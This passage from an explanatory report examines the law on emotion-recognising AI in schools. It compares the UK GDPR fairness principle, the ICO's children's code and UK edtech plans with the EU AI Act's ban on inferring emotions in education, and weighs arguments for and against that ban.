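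The code would therefore probably cover the webcam supplier if it used the footage to train its own models, but not if it only calculated scores for the school. In the second case, the code would not bind the school either. The school would still have to process the data fairly under the UK GDPR, but the best-interests standard, which the abstract ties closely to fairness, would only be good practice.

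The Digital Futures Commission (2023), the children's rights project for which Atabey wrote her 2022 posts, challenged the ICO's reasoning in a letter, arguing that children individually request a service when they use it, even if the school bought it. It also objected that the ICO had relied on EU cases about Uber and Airbnb, which did not depend on who controlled the data processing. It later welcomed the ICO's revised guidance but listed biometrics and new AI practices among its remaining concerns.

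Parliament has since strengthened the law for children's online services. The government's guide to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that the Act does not replace the UK GDPR, which still contains the fairness principle. Section 81 of the Act, *Data protection by design*, requires providers to take account of "children's higher protection matters" when choosing safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists these matters as how best to protect and support children, their lower awareness of the risks, and their different needs at different ages. The ICO's *How do we make sure our use of personal information is fair?* notes that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

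Section 81 covers only information society services that children are likely to use, so it has much the same gap as the design code. The House of Lords also got the government to commit to a code of practice for education technology, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law*. The ICO has promised to begin work on one, a promise the charity welcomed in *ICO audit confirms serious concerns about children’s data in education technology*. Such a code could do more for pupils than section 81 if it covered suppliers that only follow a school's instructions.

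### Atabey's later work

Atabey later went further in her 2024 post, arguing that fairness means actively promoting children's rights as well as avoiding harm. The ICO's guidance is less demanding, treating processing as fair if people would reasonably expect it and it does them no unjustified harm. On Atabey's reading, a webcam tool that did not benefit pupils would be unfair even if it did not harm them. The evidence of benefit is weak, so this reading makes a general case against emotional AI in schools easier to defend, but a school could reasonably object that it goes beyond what the regulator currently asks.

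Atabey has also followed up her call to listen to children. At CHI 2025, a human-computer interaction conference, she, Cara Wilson, Lachlan Urquhart and Burkhard Schafer presented a cross-cultural study of children's views on AI and fair data processing in the future of their education.

In 2026 Atabey, Kim Ringmar Sylwander and Sonia Livingstone used the design code to audit five generative AI tools: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool.AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. They write on MediaLaws that they chose the tools in consultation with young people, teachers and technical experts. They walked through each product, compared its privacy policy and marketing with the code's 15 standards, and used a browser tool to see who was tracking the user. None of the five fully conformed. The problems included advertising or analytics cookies that undermined privacy claims, consent screens that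 nudged users to accept tracking, and a frequent lack of accessible ways for children to exercise their rights.

The published results are work in progress and reflect the researchers' judgement, not a regulator's. The audit did not test classroom emotion recognition, so it is no evidence that the products Atabey and Scarff criticised in 2023 break the code. It does show how little an outsider can check, because for four of the five tools the researchers could not find enough public information to judge the company's data protection impact assessment. Parents who wanted to challenge the webcam in the maths lesson might well have the same problem.

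## Fairness, the EU ban and permitted use compared

Parents in the EU would not need to see the supplier's paperwork before objecting to the webcam that scores attention in maths, because Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits most software of this kind in schools. A careful impact assessment does not make prohibited software lawful. Some researchers would instead allow emotional AI where it helps people learn, as long as schools follow certain safeguards. Atabey and Scarff rely on the fairness principle in their abstract, rather than on either of these approaches.

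### What the ban covers

The Article forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system to "infer emotions of a natural person" in a workplace or educational institution, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban therefore applies to the company that sells the software as well as the school.

As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, the ban applies only when all its conditions are met. Someone must sell or use the system, it must infer emotions, it must do so at work or in education, and neither exception can apply.

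The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, a condition that the Article does not state. On this reading, software that guesses a pupil's mood from typed text is outside the ban. The guidelines use the AI Act's own definition of biometric data, under which the data need not identify anyone. But under Recital 14, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Articles, the term should be read "in the light of" the GDPR's narrower definition. If the Court of Justice applied that definition strictly, a classroom camera that never identified anyone could fall outside the ban. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because the ban would otherwise miss many systems that infer emotions.

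Recital 18 gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, shame and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Software may also detect a smile or a raised voice, as long as nobody uses this to infer an emotion. Attention is not among the examples, but the guidelines treat attitudes as emotions so that sellers can't avoid the ban by changing a label. The ban therefore probably covers the webcam tool. However, a supplier could claim that its software looks for tired pupils rather than bored ones, even though both involve analysing the same drooping eyelids.

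Commentators disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as a plan to cheat in an exam. Kupiec writes that it explicitly does, and the Dutch data protection authority reads it the same way. But the Article mentions only emotions. Intentions appear in the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the Article does not use. Going by the text, software that predicts cheating from eye movements is outside the ban unless it also infers an emotion, such as nervousness.

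The guidelines interpret "educational institutions" broadly, to include admissions procedures and every level of education, but they interpret the exceptions narrowly. A school can't use the medical exception for a dashboard of pupils' general well-being or stress, and therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. Under both exceptions, the use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose.

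American schools have bought microphones meant to detect aggression, which EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, describes in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024). EPIC cites a 2019 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into one such detector, which its developers had trained in a Dutch pub district. Cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. A European school could invoke the safety exception by arguing that fights endanger pupils' health, but it would have trouble showing that a device set off by coughing is strictly necessary.

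The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that enforcement of the Act's prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor. After only four months of enforcement, it is too early to judge how well the ban works.

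### Poor accuracy or unequal power

Recital 44 gives two reasons for the ban. The first is doubt about the science, based on limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The second is the imbalance of power at work and in education. Lawyers disagree about which reason the ban depends on.

Prégent (2025) raised the problem in the title of *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban*. Kupiec, without naming any critics, summarises the criticism that if legislators banned emotion recognition because it doesn't work, the ban is no longer justified once it does. He rejects this reading. He thinks the main reason for the ban is that schools have power over pupils, and that turning pupils' feelings into something an institution acts on makes them more dependent and undermines their dignity, even if the system is perfectly accurate.

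Kupiec has the stronger argument under current law. The Article sets no accuracy threshold, so a company can't escape the ban by building a more accurate model. The dispute matters more for the ban's future, because if the science improved, companies could draw on Recital 44 to make a good case to legislators for relaxing the ban.

Each reason also explains only part of the rule. Poor accuracy cannot explain why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, because a system that misreads faces in a classroom will misread them in a shop too. Unequal power explains that limit well, but not why the Commission leaves out typed text. A school has just as much power over a pupil whether software infers her mood from an essay or from her face. Anyone who accepts Kupiec's argument should probably want the ban to cover text too.

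### Calls for a wider ban

EPIC wants to ban emotion recognition everywhere. It argues that the technology doesn't work, that people often can't refuse it and that organisations find new uses for the data. It reports that some schools took monitoring software supposedly meant to prevent self-harm and used it to track searches about sexual orientation and gender identity, which outed students to their parents. EPIC also cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology which found that monitoring led more often to discipline than to greater safety.

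These examples support strict limits in schools more strongly than they support a ban in all contexts. The search monitoring did not involve reading emotions, and an adult who tries a mood-tracking app at home can delete it. If EPIC is right that the technology doesn't work, that would be a reason to ban it at home too, but the law usually lets adults buy products that do little and regulates what sellers may claim about them.

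In *Security, Affective Computing, and the Protection of the Free Mind* (2027, in press), Rinaldi objects to the Act's exemptions for the military, national security and law enforcement. He argues that when governments allow surveillance in exceptional cases, it later becomes routine. He proposes an absolute ban based on freedom of thought, with a right to "affective integrity", or to experience emotions without technology observing or inferring them.

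Such a right would answer Prégent's question because it would not depend on how well the software works. But it would raise the difficulties Scarff encountered, especially whether a fleeting emotion counts as a thought. An absolute right would also leave little room for the medical exception, even if a patient wanted the treatment. For pupils, the more immediate gap is in protection for text, because many already type to chatbots.

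### The case for allowing it

The best argument for emotional AI in education concerns a computer tutor working with one learner, rather than cameras that watch a whole class. McStay traces the idea to Rosalind Picard, who coined the term affective computing. In 2001 she and her colleagues described a computerised "learning companion" that would track a child's feelings and respond to them. Forbes-Riley and Litman later worked on tutors that assess both whether a spoken answer is right and how certain the learner sounds. This is useful because a pupil who gives the right answer in a doubtful voice may have guessed, and a good human tutor would ask her to explain it.

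In *Affective Artificial Intelligence in E-Learning*, Kontis and Anastasiadou argue for using emotional AI in online courses. Most such courses take no account of how learners feel, which they say can lead to frustration, fatigue and isolation. They would allow the technology if learners knew what emotional data it collected, if it did not nudge or manipulate their feelings, if it allowed for differences in how people express emotions, and if the institution took responsibility for oversight. McStay, who opposes emotional AI in schools, agrees that educational software in general could improve children's chances where classes are overcrowded or schools are far away.

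Kontis and Anastasiadou offer a conceptual argument and plan to test their framework later. They admit that a school could use the same data to monitor or categorise students. The learning gains reported by Luján-Mora and by Jie and Li for their systems do not establish that emotion detection improves learning either. To show that it does, a supplier would need to give the same tutor to two randomly chosen groups, switch on emotion detection for only one, and compare their results on the same test some weeks later.

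If the group with emotion detection did much better, a school could argue that the tutoring software was necessary. The maths teacher with the webcam could hardly argue that. If the software also kept its result private and had an off switch, it might well pass the fairness test.

An EU school still could not use the software if it used a camera or a microphone, because the Article makes no exception for software that helps pupils learn. This is the ban's main drawback. Kupiec thinks the ban applies only where the results can affect a learner's legal or factual situation, which could exempt a private tutor. But his examples are role-play exercises for actors and teachers, and the Article contains no such condition. A supplier would take a considerable risk by relying on his reading.

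### A fixed rule or a flexible principle

Under the EU ban, a head teacher can find out before she signs the contract that she may not buy the webcam software. Pupils don't have to prove that it harmed them, and nobody has to weigh its benefits. This is a great advantage in the case of classroom cameras, because the facts vary little from school to school. Pupils have to be there and the school holds the power, so judging each case separately would take time without changing many results.

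The fairness principle works better than the ban where the facts vary. Tutoring software that detects frustration in a typed message and offers a hint is very different from software that reports the frustration to the head of year, although both are outside the ban. Fairness also covers products that sellers have designed around the wording of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear whether the ban covers software with another main purpose, such as monitoring an exam, that also infers emotions. The fairness principle applies whichever purpose is the main one.

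| Case | EU education ban | Fairness principle |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam tool in an EU school | Probably applies, though attention is not among the Act's examples of emotions | Applies as well; the tool is probably unfair |
| Same tool in a UK school | Does not apply | Applies through the UK GDPR; the tool is probably unfair |
| School tutor that infers mood from typed text | Does not apply, according to the Commission's guidelines | Outcome uncertain; it depends on who sees the result and what they do with it |
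| Medical device that reads a pupil's emotions | Does not apply in the EU if the use is medical and strictly necessary | Use can be fair; health data also need a special legal ground |
| App that a child uses at home, outside any school | Does not apply | Outcome uncertain; in the UK the design code probably applies too |

EU schools have to follow both the AI Act and the GDPR. Kupiec cites Article 2(7) of the Act, under which the GDPR continues to apply whenever someone processes personal data, so a school that relied on the medical exception would still have to process pupils' data fairly. Emotion recognition outside the ban counts as high-risk under the Act, which brings further duties, but the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, much of the protection for a child whose face is read by an app at home has to come from data protection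 law.

EPIC argues that emotion recognition already violates the GDPR because it is neither necessary nor proportionate. If so, the ban mostly spells out what schools should already have concluded. It would still be worthwhile, since an organisation can recognise a risk and go ahead anyway, as Budapest Bank did when it used a system it had itself assessed as high-risk.

### What the UK is planning

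The ban does not bind UK schools, but a British company that sells to schools in the EU must obey it. British pupils therefore rely mainly on the fairness principle for protection, together with equality and human rights law.

In England, the Department for Education expects generative AI products for learners to detect distress. Its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, list signs such as "negative emotional cues in language or behaviour", mentions of self-harm and a sudden rise in use at night. A product should then point the pupil to support or alert the school's safeguarding lead. It should also give teachers data on how personally and emotionally each pupil engages with it, without directly disclosing what the pupil wrote.

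There is a good reason for this, since it would be indefensible for a chatbot to carry on explaining fractions to a child who has just mentioned suicide. The standards also include safeguards. Products should avoid prompting pupils to talk about their feelings, store as little data as possible and use it for nothing else. But an alert about suicide is easier to justify than a regular report on every pupil's emotional engagement. The fairness principle allows the two to be treated differently, while the EU ban would cover neither if the software worked only from text.

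On 10 November 2026 the department began consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology. It would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if too few companies took part, according to *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026). Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", as Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reported. That aim does not address whether products may infer children's emotions. An assessor could perhaps fail a webcam tool because it made pupils anxious, but a school should not rely on that happening. A week earlier an education minister, Paul Waugh, had said the government was also working on a code of practice for such products, according to Tes' *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (2026).

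The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has been more direct about emotions. In *Where we will focus*, it describes systems that try to infer them from physical or behavioural characteristics as "speculative" and considers the risk of bias particularly acute. It planned to set a "high threshold of lawfulness" for these systems, according to Inside Privacy's *The ICO’s AI and biometrics strategy*. However, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (March 2026) covers recruitment, the police and AI agents but does not mention emotion inference.

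The ICO could set that threshold in its planned code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Since 12 May 2026 it has had a legal duty to write the code, which must include a part on children's data, as Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The duty does not require the ICO to cover emotion inference. Courts will have to take the code into account, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027. The ICO is also planning research on AI's impact on children, which the news service MLex expects to feed into the code (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK privacy regulator eyes bigger AI role with statutory code, sandbox*).

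The separate code on educational technology would be another suitable place. The ICO prepared for it by auditing 28 companies, which accepted 98 percent of its 596 recommendations, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*. The companies had volunteered, so others may well do worse. In its report on the audits, the ICO acknowledged that children often have little choice about the technology their schools use, as Burges Salmon's *ICO spotlight on Edtech* notes. Kupiec sees the same imbalance of power behind the EU ban. If the ICO wrote in either code that monitoring pupils' emotions by camera is normally unfair, British schools would have much of the certainty that EU schools already have, and the regulator could still judge a private tutor's use of the technology on its merits.

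### The article's place in the debate

There is no evidence that Atabey and Scarff influenced the EU ban or the British plans. Kupiec and the Future of Privacy Forum both analyse the ban in detail without mentioning the article, though others may have cited it. The main calls for a ban are also older than the article. The EU's data protection bodies called for one in 2021, and McStay notes that the Council of Europe called for strict limits and bans in education and the workplace that year.
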